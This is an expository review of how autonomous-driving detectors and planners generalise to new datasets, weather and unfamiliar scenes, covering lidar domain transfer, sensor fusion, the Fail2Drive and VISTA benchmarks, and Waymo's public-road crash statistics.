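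Automatic labels helped a detector adapt from cars to a bicycle in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026). The detector, trained on scans from cars, scored 48.4 on scans from a bicycle, and 71.8 after further training on automatically labelled bicycle scans. Its score for pedestrians rose from 27.9 to 59.7.

### Other countries, other cars

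In an influential early study, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues examined how detectors perform in another country. They trained lidar detectors on five datasets and tested each detector on the others. KITTI came from the area around Karlsruhe, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft from Palo Alto, and Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was more than 70 percent of the volume they covered together.

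A detector trained on the Waymo dataset had an average precision of 67.9 on cars of moderate difficulty in that dataset, while one trained on KITTI had 12.3. On KITTI's cars, the detector trained on KITTI scored 68.9 and the one trained on Waymo scored 13.2.

The detectors had found most of these cars but drawn the boxes badly. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap to below 40 percent, detectors trained on other data did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on KITTI. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a car, so a detector estimates how far the car extends behind them from the cars in its training data. Cars in KITTI are smaller than those in the American data. A box in the right place but 12 percent too small in every dimension has an overlap of $0.88^3$, or 68 percent, and counts as a miss under the original requirement.

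Their correction needed only the average size of cars in the new place. They resized the cars in the original training scans by the difference between the two averages, changing both the points and the boxes, and trained the detector further on the altered scans. The score for training on KITTI and testing on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 49.4, and the score for the reverse rose from 13.2 to 47.1. That recovered about two thirds of the loss in one direction and three fifths in the other. Adding the size difference to the detector's output boxes instead worked poorly, because the boxes had already moved part of the way towards the new sizes. Further training on ten labelled scenes from the new place scored slightly higher than resizing, at 55.3 and 51.8.

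Lidar looks better in these results than in the first scores. A self-driving car that brakes for a pickup truck will usually stop in time even if the box is half a metre too short. But the experiment covered only cars, which are common in every country, so it is weak evidence about rare objects.

Later work suggests that size was only part of the explanation. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, blame a shortcut based on position. Detectors usually receive the coordinates of every point, and different datasets use different coordinate systems. A detector can learn where cars tend to appear in those coordinates instead of learning their shape. Malić and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a description of the local shape in each small cell of space. For the $N$ points $p_i$ in a cell, with mean position $\mu$, they calculate

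$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top},$$

which describes how the points spread out around their mean. If a cell's points all move ten metres together, $\mu$ changes but $\Sigma$ stays the same. A detector trained on Waymo with ordinary coordinates scored 19.3 for cars in KITTI. With the local description, it scored 78.8, without any information about German car sizes.

Their results for a second detector, CenterPoint, show how much the scores depend on the pair of training and test datasets. The scores are averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Each detector in the last row used the local description and was trained on the three datasets it was not tested on.

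| Training data | KITTI (Germany) | ONCE (China) | nuScenes (USA, Singapore) | Waymo (USA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 47.4 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| ONCE | 43.0 | 60.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| nuScenes | 12.6 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 0.9 |
| Waymo | 34.2 | 28.8 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Other three, local shape | 53.9 | 37.8 | 8.2 | 23.8 |

The detector trained in China did nearly as well in Germany as the one trained there, but the German-trained detector almost completely failed on Waymo. A detector trained on three datasets with the local description did better on KITTI than one trained on KITTI itself, but on the other datasets it did much worse than detectors trained on them. It did worst on nuScenes, whose scans have about 25,000 points, compared with 160,000 for Waymo. In nuScenes, 94 percent of the occupied cells contain only one or two points, which is too few to describe a shape. For the same reason,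 Malić and colleagues (2025) used the local description only within 30 metres, and ordinary coordinates beyond that, in their winning entry to a competition on unfamiliar sensor placements.

Some of the loss between datasets comes from differences in labeling, not perception. For example, Waymo includes the rider in a bicycle's box and nuScenes doesn't. *UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well networks estimate the movement of each lidar point between scans, a task that doesn't involve naming objects. On Argoverse 2, a network trained on Waymo had an error of 0.199, almost the same as the 0.192 of one trained on Argoverse 2 itself, although the sensors differ. A network trained on nuScenes did much worse, at 0.357, which the paper attributes to its having fewer training examples.

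Camera detectors show a similar pattern. In *OV3D-Bench* (2026), a camera detector trained on KITTI scored only 35 percent as high on nuScenes as one trained on nuScenes. The share of objects that detectors found, whether or not they classified them correctly, changed much less between datasets. With both kinds of sensor, detecting objects seems to transfer to new datasets better than classifying them.

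### Fog, rain and snow

Weather changes the points themselves. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, simulated eight kinds of damage to lidar scans at three levels of severity, which gave them about 476,000 altered scans. In their fog model, the strength of an object's return falls by a factor of

$$e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $R$ is its distance and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the fog weakens light. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. If $\alpha$ is 0.03 per metre, a car at 20 metres returns 30 percent of its usual signal, and one at 50 metres returns 5 percent. The fog also reflects light. If its echo is stronger than the car's, the simulator moves the point into the fog, so the car loses a point and an empty piece of air gains one.

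Other kinds of damage mainly remove points. A wet road weakens the return from the ground, dark paint reflects little of the laser's light, and dust or insects on the sensor can block entire beams. Kong and colleagues compared the scores of 34 networks on clean and damaged scans. Networks that scored better on clean scans did not keep a larger share of their score on damaged ones, and some kept a smaller share. Some of the newest networks for labelling individual points were less robust than the older baseline.

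Yang and Bos ran five detectors trained on KITTI on scans of real snowfall in Michigan, in which snowflakes made up between 0.7 and 28 percent of the points. Surprisingly, accuracy rose with the amount of falling snow. The flakes themselves did harm, since removing them from the scans raised average precision by a further 6.7 points on average. But cars returned more points in heavier snow. Yang and Bos think this is because a layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters light back to the sensor that bare paint would reflect away. They compared only lighter snow with heavier snow, and only for cars, so snow could still make pedestrians harder to detect.

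### How a fused system comes to lean on one sensor

Because lidar and cameras have different weaknesses, many systems fuse their data in one network. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often each sensor finds objects that the other misses. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. Both detectors found 38 percent of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22 percent, only the camera detector found 9 percent, and neither found the remaining 31 percent. Distance explains much of that last figure, which rose from 5 percent within 10 metres to 58 percent beyond 50 metres.

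The camera helped most with small objects. Seventeen percent of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 3 percent of trucks. Even within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed about 16 percent of objects, and the camera detector found two thirds of those. Lidar measurements are dense at that range, so having too few points is unlikely to explain all of these misses.

A fused network can still fail to use the camera when it matters, for much the same reason that training leaves shortcuts uncorrected. If lidar alone gives the right boxes in 98 of 100 training scenes, only the other two do much to strengthen the camera branch. *CCF* (2026) found that a common type of fused detector underuses its camera branch in this way.

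A detector that combines camera and lidar data can rely so heavily on lidar that it performs poorly without it. *LiteFusion* (2025) reports that BEVFusion, a widely used detector of this kind, scored 71.4 percent on nuScenes's overall detection measure with both sensors. Without the lidar points, it scored 7.1 percent, far below detectors that use only cameras, even though it still received every image. ALVINN, by contrast, made little use of its laser input.

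Newer benchmarks corrupt both lidar and camera data. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) adds the effects of bad weather and other faults to both kinds of data in nuScenes. The test set in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) removes lidar beams or cameras, and applies heavy fog, snow and motion blur to data from both sensors at once. On this test set, all the detectors that combine lidar and camera data lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar scans than from corrupted images.

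Developers can counter this imbalance by hiding a sensor during training. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* describes a network trained with both sensors half of the time, without lidar a quarter of the time and without cameras a quarter of the time. The network therefore has to learn to detect objects with either sensor alone. However, a blank sensor is probably easier to handle than one that returns plausible but wrong points.

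Cao and colleagues made the weighting easier to inspect. They built a map that estimates each sensor's reliability from distance, direction and point density. Adding the map to four fused detectors raised mean average precision by at most 1.3 points, a small gain, but an engineer can check the map before the car drives. The detectors still combine the map with learned weights, so it explains only part of what they do.

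### Stopping for any cluster of points

A car with lidar can also brake for an obstacle without recognising it. For example, TransFuser's simple hand-written rule for creeping forward makes the car brake for lidar points ahead, regardless of what they belong to.

A fuller check would start by fitting a surface to the road and discarding the points that lie on it. It would then group nearby points among those left and work out which strip of road the car is about to cover. If a group of at least five points, say, lay in that strip within stopping distance, the car would brake. No step needs training data, so the car would brake for a horse-drawn carriage just as it would for another car. The check could also override a learned planner, which is useful because a lidar-equipped driving model has hit visible obstacles in controlled tests.

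The check works less well at high speed. A car's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ its deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 54 kilometres per hour and 90 metres from 108. With the beam spacing of KITTI's sensor, a box half a metre high and wide returns about 18 points at 26 metres but only one or two at 90. A threshold of five points would catch the box in town and miss it on a motorway until it was too late to stop. A threshold of one point would make the car brake for almost any stray reflection.

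False stops are the main drawback. Steam, spray behind a truck, a drifting plastic bag and falling snow can appear in lidar scans as clusters of points. The snowiest scan that Yang and Bos used contained 19,386 snow points. Lidar commonly makes ten scans a second, or 36,000 an hour, so if one scan in 100,000 triggered a false alarm, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. A sudden stop can also cause a rear-end collision.

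Engineers can require the cluster to appear in three scans in a row. That adds a fifth of a second, or 3 metres of travel at 54 kilometres per hour, and removes many brief false alarms. It works less well on spray, which can hang behind a truck for much longer. Engineers can also filter out snow, as Yang and Bos did, by removing isolated points and those with faint returns. But a dark tyre far down the road may also return only a few faint points, so a filter strong enough for a blizzard could remove the tyre.

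The check misses some hazards, such as a pothole, which puts no points above the road surface, or a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, who is not yet in the car's path. Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by having the car slow gently for distant clusters and brake hard only for close ones that persist. They could also let a learned detector cancel the braking when it identifies steam or a plastic bag, but then a mistake by the detector could again cause the car to hit something solid.

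## How much does driving worsen in controlled tests of unfamiliar scenes?

In simulation, learned planners do drive into things that their sensors pick up. A hand-written rule that brakes for any cluster of lidar points is worth its false alarms only if planners make this mistake. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed only one element of a scene, so they could trace any change in the driving to that element.

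In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, the simulator in which TransFuser learned to drive. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic. The familiar route contains either a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian walking across the road, or an ordinary drive. The altered route contains one of 17 kinds of scene that CARLA's standard set lacks, such as a zebra walking across the road in place of the pedestrian. The routes average 219 metres, so each one tests a single situation. Developers may pretrain their models on any general images and text, but may not train them on the altered scenes.

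The benchmark uses two scores. The driving score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction. If a collision has a penalty factor of 0.6, a car that finishes the route after one collision scores 60 out of 100. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes properly, so a collision means failure however mild it was. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean,

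$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{DS} \cdot \mathrm{SR}}{\mathrm{DS} + \mathrm{SR}},$$

which is high only if both the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) are high.

The tests covered seven learned models. TCP and SimLingo each use one front camera, and UniAD, HiP-AD and Orion use six. SimLingo and Orion include language models. TransFuser++, the improved version of TransFuser, is the only one with lidar. PlanT 2.0 has no sensors because the simulator gives it the true positions of objects.

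All seven did worse on the altered routes. Their average success rate fell from 63 percent to 48 percent, and the average relative fall was 22.8 percent. PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall, from 85 to 58 percent, followed by SimLingo, from 79 to 55 percent. Orion had the smallest, from 52 to 46 percent, but its lower starting rate left less room to fall.

How much driving worsened depended heavily on what the altered scene required of the car. The table shows the average relative fall in the harmonic mean for the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

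| What the car has to do | Examples | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Something new | Wait at a fully blocked road, follow pedestrians walking in the lane | 53.6% |
| Steer round something unfamiliar | A car parked at an odd angle, an unknown obstacle | 33.6% |
| Brake for something unfamiliar | An animal, a partly covered stop sign | 7.2% |
| Carry on as normal | Roadworks in the oncoming lane, a crowd on the pavement | 4.4% |

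The models' braking generalized well to new objects. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often reacted correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. Stickers and snow on stop signs had little effect on three of the four models. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent, but only because it stopped too far from the line.

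### Walls, cones and hay bales

All four models dropped from a harmonic mean of about 100 to zero when a wall blocked the same road. The wall carried a full-size photograph of a road in four of the five cases and was brick in the fifth. The car only had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. SimLingo sometimes tried to change lanes around the wall. At other times it planned a path along the road in the photograph, and it correctly identified a vehicle in the picture.

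A camera-only system could plausibly mistake a photograph for a road, but TransFuser++ also hit the wall, despite its lidar. It made the same kind of mistake with more ordinary obstacles. In one group of scenes, large, unfamiliar objects blocked the lane. They were plainly visible in both the camera image and the lidar scan, yet TransFuser++ scored only 22.8 and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. In one example from Gerstenecker and colleagues, the lidar points outline the obstacle, but the network doesn't put a box around it.

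When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ sometimes correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. Its score fell by 27 percent in these scenes, the smallest fall of the four, so it evidently handled some of them. In the others, a rule to brake for any persistent cluster of lidar points would probably have stopped the car, whether or not the detector recognised the obstacle.

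The roadworks scenes show that the networks had learned to rely on different cues. A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. TransFuser++ had come to depend on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones, which is what the theory of underspecification predicts when two cues always appear together.

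Each of these cases uses only a handful of routes, with three runs per route, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. The pedestrian case is more relevant to real driving than the wall painted to look like a road, because drivers are far more likely to meet people walking in their lane. SimLingo scored 98.5 on the roads used for the pedestrian test when they were empty. When a group of pedestrians walked ahead of the car, it scored 19.7 and collided in 87 percent of drives. Its text output often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

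### A planner that knows where everything is

PlanT 2.0 had the best score of the seven on familiar routes but the largest relative fall on altered ones. It did not need to recognise anything in an image, so the fall was a failure of planning rather than perception, and better cameras or a better detector would not have helped.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already tested this planner in *PlanT 2.0* by editing its list of objects and checking the path it planned. When they moved a construction site out of the car's lane, first to the opposite lane and then to the edge of the road, the planner still steered as if the site were in the way. When they kept the site in the lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the warning sign.

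They also found a shortcut involving the car's own position. When the car has to pull out round an obstacle into a lane with oncoming traffic, the rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 learned from waits until the road is clear. In the training data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore always has a clear road ahead. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, despite the oncoming traffic.

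PlanT 2.0 also copied the expert's paths too closely. The expert always changed lanes along much the same curve, so when the researchers placed the car nearer to the obstacle than usual, the planner did not steer more sharply and its path ran into the obstacle. Familiar surroundings did not prevent these failures. Nearly 40 percent of the planner's training data came from Town13, the simulated town that Fail2Drive uses.

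It is not certain which objects were on the list PlanT 2.0 received in the Fail2Drive tests. In its original design, the only static objects on the list came from construction scenes. If the wall was missing from the list, we could not judge PlanT 2.0's planning from the collision. However, PlanT 2.0 swerved widely for a mailbox on the centre line, so at least some of the new static objects were on the list. This doubt does not affect the roadworks results, because the sign and cones belong to a construction scene, or the results for roads blocked by trucks and vans, because vehicles are always on the list.

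### How much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity?

The largest figure, 53.6 percent, overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. For the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar version is the same road with nothing on it, so the new scene is harder as well as unfamiliar. The steering scenes are a cleaner test because the car has to get round an obstacle on both routes and only the obstacle changes. The four models lost about a third of their score in those scenes.

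Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's data. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent, which shows that the altered scenes can be solved. This does not show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the expert to handle these very scenes. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) later ran the extended expert in scenes that its programmers had not prepared it for. In one set, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left enough room to pass, and the expert hit it in every run.

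The experiment suggests that networks trained on CARLA's standard scenes often depend on details of those scenes, and that a small change can make them fail completely. Still, the networks usually braked for unfamiliar things that crossed their path and mostly ignored those that did not matter.

### Have later models narrowed the gap?

Developers have since tested newer models on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several of them and for its own system, which has SimLingo produce text only when a small added network predicts that the text will improve the driving. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds hand-designed driving skills and safety checks to existing models. The table gives success rates in percent.

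| System | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 31% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22% |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 30% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17% |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21% |
| SimLingo with ROSE-Drive | 95.0 | 89.0 | 6% |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99.0 | 94.0 | 5% |
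| Extended rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 2% |

The newer learned models succeed more often on altered routes, but most of them have also improved on familiar ones, so their success rate still drops by about the same proportion between the two. The gap looks wider when measured by failures. TransFuser++ failed on 21.5 percent of familiar routes and 38.9 percent of altered ones, less than double, while BridgeDrive failed on 5 percent and 25 percent, a fivefold increase. As models approach a perfect score on standard scenes, that score becomes less useful for predicting how they will handle unusual ones.

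A system that hits parked cars can also outscore one that stops safely. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on either side of a road and moved them closer together from one run to the next until no gap remained. When the gap was too narrow to drive through, TransFuser++ and TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs, while SimLingo and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. SimLingo averaged a driving score of 52 in these runs, compared with about 40 for the two that stopped, because it completed more of the route. BridgeDrive averaged only 36, but in one run with the road fully closed, it pushed through and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1.

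Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives equal weight to passing cleanly where there is room and stopping where there isn't. A car that always stops scores 0.5. TFv6, the best learned model, scored 0.60 across several kinds of scene, and the rule-based expert scored 0.74. Even the models that stopped for the parked cars rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left.

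One newer training method produced a behaviour that was missing from the standard scenes. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes further DAgger-style training that emphasises the moments just before the expert has to take over. The resulting model's success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's on altered routes and comparable on familiar ones. It slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The developers suggest that it had learned to slow down whenever its path was obstructed, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

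Adding components around a network has helped more than changing the network itself. ROSE-Drive leaves the driving model unchanged and adds a small vision-language model that identifies the kind of situation. Hand-designed skills then take over part of the driving. To get round an obstacle, for example, a skill measures the obstacle's extent and the free road beside it, then calculates a path with enough clearance. This works for any object of that size and position, including ones the car has not seen before. A final filter can brake if tracked objects or lidar points are in the car's path.

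These gains come partly from practice on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 routes to refine their skills and rules. On the 132 routes they held back, the success rate of a model called AutoMoT rose from 69 to 95 percent, but there are only 17 kinds of altered scene, so the refinement probably covered many of the same kinds. Their results from before any refinement on Fail2Drive are a fairer test. Over all 200 routes, AutoMoT's success rate had already risen from 64 to 82 percent and SimLingo's from 67 to 80. These increases were more than half of the final gain for both models, so most of the benefit did not depend on refinement on the benchmark.

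*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports similar gains from checking each planned path against the output of separate detectors. If the check rejects every path the driving model proposes, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing. The method raised the driving scores of all three models tested, and raised them more on altered routes than on familiar ones. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared, though in some of these cases the car instead stopped and did not move again. The developers had also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, which may account for some of the gain.

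### Changing the light, the season and the place

Fail2Drive puts new things on the road, whereas *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) kept the car's task the same and changed its surroundings. The experiment used VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives, and varied five factors: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Mallak and Maalouf trained most of their networks on 14 recordings of rural driving on dry summer days, with cars as the other road users, then tested them with one, two or three factors changed at once.

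A drive counted as a success if the car completed 200 steps without an event that ended it early, such as leaving the road. At 30 steps a second, 200 steps take just under seven seconds.

Three small networks learned to turn an image into steering and throttle from these recordings alone. On average across all the changed conditions, the simplest succeeded in 37 percent of drives, a convolutional network in 40 percent and a small transformer in 57 percent. For the other networks, Mallak and Maalouf left a pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small transformer to drive from its features. In two cases the pretrained model had learned from text as well as images. These networks succeeded in 84 to 89 percent of drives.

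| Network | Mean success | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no pretraining | 40% | 41% | 41% | 39% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 57% | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| With DINO features | 84% | 86% | 82% | 85% | about 40 ms |
| With CLIP features | 86% | 87% | 85% | 89% | about 67 ms |
| With BLIP-2 features | 89% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

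Both networks without pretraining succeeded in every drive under the conditions they trained on. A single change lowered the convolutional network's success rate by 59 points and the transformer's by 37, and further changes lowered the rates much less. With pretrained features, the number of changes made almost no difference.

The best features, from BLIP-2, are far too slow to use in this form. Each decision takes 2.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 54 kilometres per hour covers about 35 metres. With DINO the car covers 60 centimetres, and the success rate is only about 4 points lower, so a developer could get most of the benefit at a practical speed.

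Success rates also varied widely between conditions, which averages don't show. With BLIP-2 features, the car succeeded in 97 percent of drives when animals replaced cars and 92 percent at night, but in only 61 percent when the scenery changed from rural to urban. Adding recordings of rural driving at night to the training data raised the urban figure to 70 percent and lowered success in the original conditions by less than 2 points. So pretraining made the networks much less sensitive to lighting and season, but they still had trouble with streets laid out differently from the country roads they had learned on.

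On average across the networks, changing to urban scenery and changing to night each reduced success by about 31 percent, compared with 10 percent for animals and 7 percent for rain. Changing to an urban scene at night reduced it by 29 percent, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make up for some of the darkness. Combining a new season with night was far worse in some cases, with a change from spring days to summer nights reducing success by 81 percent. But that figure must come from networks trained in spring, and spring recordings generally gave the poorest results, so the drop may be due as much to weak training as to the combination of changes.

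Giving the networks 16 consecutive images instead of one did not help. The transformer's mean success fell from 57 to 49 percent, which would fit the copycat problem, though Mallak and Maalouf did not test for that. With 16 images, the transformer failed in 39 percent of drives even under its own training conditions. It had not learned to drive well enough for its small drop in success after the first change, from 61 to 60.5 percent, to count as resilience. Mallak and Maalouf nevertheless describe the networks with several images as more resilient to that change because of this small drop.

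#### Did more recordings help?

According to the abstract, going from 5 recordings to 14 raised success by 11.8 points, but the figures in the body of the paper do not support attributing all of that gain to the number of recordings. The 5 recordings came from spring, with a mean success of 45.4 percent, and the 14 came from summer, with 57.2 percent. When Mallak and Maalouf trained the same network on 5 summer recordings, it scored 52.4 percent, so going from 5 summer recordings to 14 added 4.8 points.

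The choice of season made a bigger difference. Networks trained on five summer recordings scored 7 points higher than those trained on five spring ones, and a single autumn recording, at 51.5 percent, also beat the five from spring. Each network was tested only on conditions it had not trained on, so these averages do not cover exactly the same drives. The same problem affects the finding that networks trained in winter snow coped best with a single change in conditions, with 98 percent success. The conditions one change away from a snowy winter day differ from those one change away from a dry summer day, and they may be easier.

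### Why pretraining helped in one experiment and not the other

SimLingo also builds on a pretrained vision-language model, yet its success rate fell by 31 percent in Fail2Drive, a larger drop than for TransFuser++ or HiP-AD. The success rate of Orion, which also includes a language model, fell by only 12 percent, but from a much lower starting point. These results don't show that pretraining consistently makes driving robust.

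The results most likely differ because the two experiments require different kinds of action. In VISTA, the right action is nearly always to follow the road. A network trained on millions of pictures can produce similar descriptions of a road by day and by night, so the small driving network can respond to both in the same way. In Fail2Drive, the hardest scenes require an action that the training data never paired with anything similar. The network may describe a hay bale well, but if no recorded driver ever stopped and waited for one to go away, the training data give it no reason to connect that description with that action.

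The results by category fit this explanation. SimLingo lost 9 percent of its score where it had to brake for something unfamiliar, but 64 percent where it had to do something new. PlanT 2.0 also fits the explanation, because it is given the true positions of objects and so gains nothing from better image features.

Whether developers freeze the pretrained network may also matter. Mallak and Maalouf froze theirs, so driving data could not alter it. According to Ling and colleagues, SimLingo has at least 300 million trainable parameters, so driving data could greatly reshape its features around CARLA's few obstacles. Nobody has yet run the same network both frozen and trainable on both tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

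The black-box argument assumes that training constrains a network only on data similar to its training data, and whether that is true therefore depends on what counts as training. Pretraining greatly widens the range of images a network can handle, but so far it has done much less to widen the range of driving behaviors the network learns.

### How far do simulated results apply to real roads?

All of these results come from simulators, and the networks were research models trained on small amounts of data. CARLA probably exaggerates some of the brittleness, because its standard scenes reuse a few obstacles in a few arrangements and its expert drives round them the same way every time. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who studied PlanT 2.0, trace most of its failures to this lack of variety. A fleet of real cars records roadworks with and without cones, in many layouts, and human drivers who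 react to them in different ways. A network trained on those recordings would be less likely to treat the cones as the signal to change lanes.

In other respects, simulation may be too easy. Simulated cameras and lidar have fewer faults than real ones, and simulated road users follow scripts. Researchers can also only build the strange scenes they think of, whereas the black-box argument is mostly about scenes nobody has thought of. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge in *Fail2Drive* that robustness in CARLA does not guarantee robustness on real roads, but argue that it is necessary. That is debatable, because a network trained only on real video might do badly in CARLA simply because the graphics differ from that video, and still drive well on a real street.

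VISTA avoids the artificial graphics, but its drives are very short. If each seven-second drive is independent of the last, a car that succeeds in 88.5 percent of them has about a one in three chance of getting through a full minute, so the best network in the experiment was robust only compared with the others.

Some evidence suggests that the results are not limited to CARLA. AutoAgent0's checks also raised success rates in NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic simulator, and helped the weaker driving models most. Ling and colleagues found that producing text selectively also improved plans on NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real driving, though they caution that this does not replace tests on real vehicles. More realistic versions of the Fail2Drive experiment will take time. Bulat and colleagues note that simulators that use neural networks to generate realistic images still need too much computation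 for the many repeated runs such tests require, and that nobody can yet certify the exact geometry of their scenes.

Fail2Drive would not give a crash rate even if it were perfectly realistic, because it tests a printed wall about as often as pedestrians in the lane, although real drivers meet such pedestrians far more often. A model that always fails at the wall but never elsewhere could be very safe, unlike one that occasionally hits pedestrians in the lane. To estimate risk from results like these, researchers need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the roads where a car will drive.

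## What do the records of driverless cars on public roads show?

The best evidence on how often strange scenes lead to harm on real roads comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

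The driving record is the strongest evidence against the black-box argument. Suppose a car meets a truly strange scene once every 10,000 miles. The fleet would then have met about 27,000 such scenes, and it had about 180 injury crashes in total. Even if strange scenes caused all of those crashes, more than 99 percent of the scenes would have passed without an injury.

The table shows the main types of injury crash. Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

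| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The gap is even wider for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 3 of these, compared with an expected 58.

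### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Nobody records human driving as completely as Waymo records its own, so Waymo's researchers have to estimate the human crash rate used as a benchmark. They start with police crash reports and official estimates of distance driven for the counties where Waymo's cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with Waymo's, which includes crashes where another driver hits a Waymo car.

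The next step corrects the benchmark for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32 percent of injury crashes. This raises the benchmark by nearly half, to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below it instead of 82 percent. The figures for serious injuries include no such correction, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it.

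The last step adjusts the human benchmark for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 4.8. If the fleet had one crash per million miles, its crash rate would be 64 percent below the unadjusted benchmark and 79 percent below the adjusted one. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can make a large difference to the result.

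Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo's researchers lack the mileage data to adjust for time of day. They also compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones and those in old cars. The age of the human drivers' cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for those in the newest cars. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

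The benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it gives no comparison for freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their most persistent problems.

### What outside researchers found

Waymo did this analysis itself, although its methods have been peer-reviewed and it publishes the list of crashes it counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has since checked the result in a different way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to federal regulators. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents involving several companies' cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They then excluded incidents that weren't real crashes, took place off public roads or happened while a human was driving.

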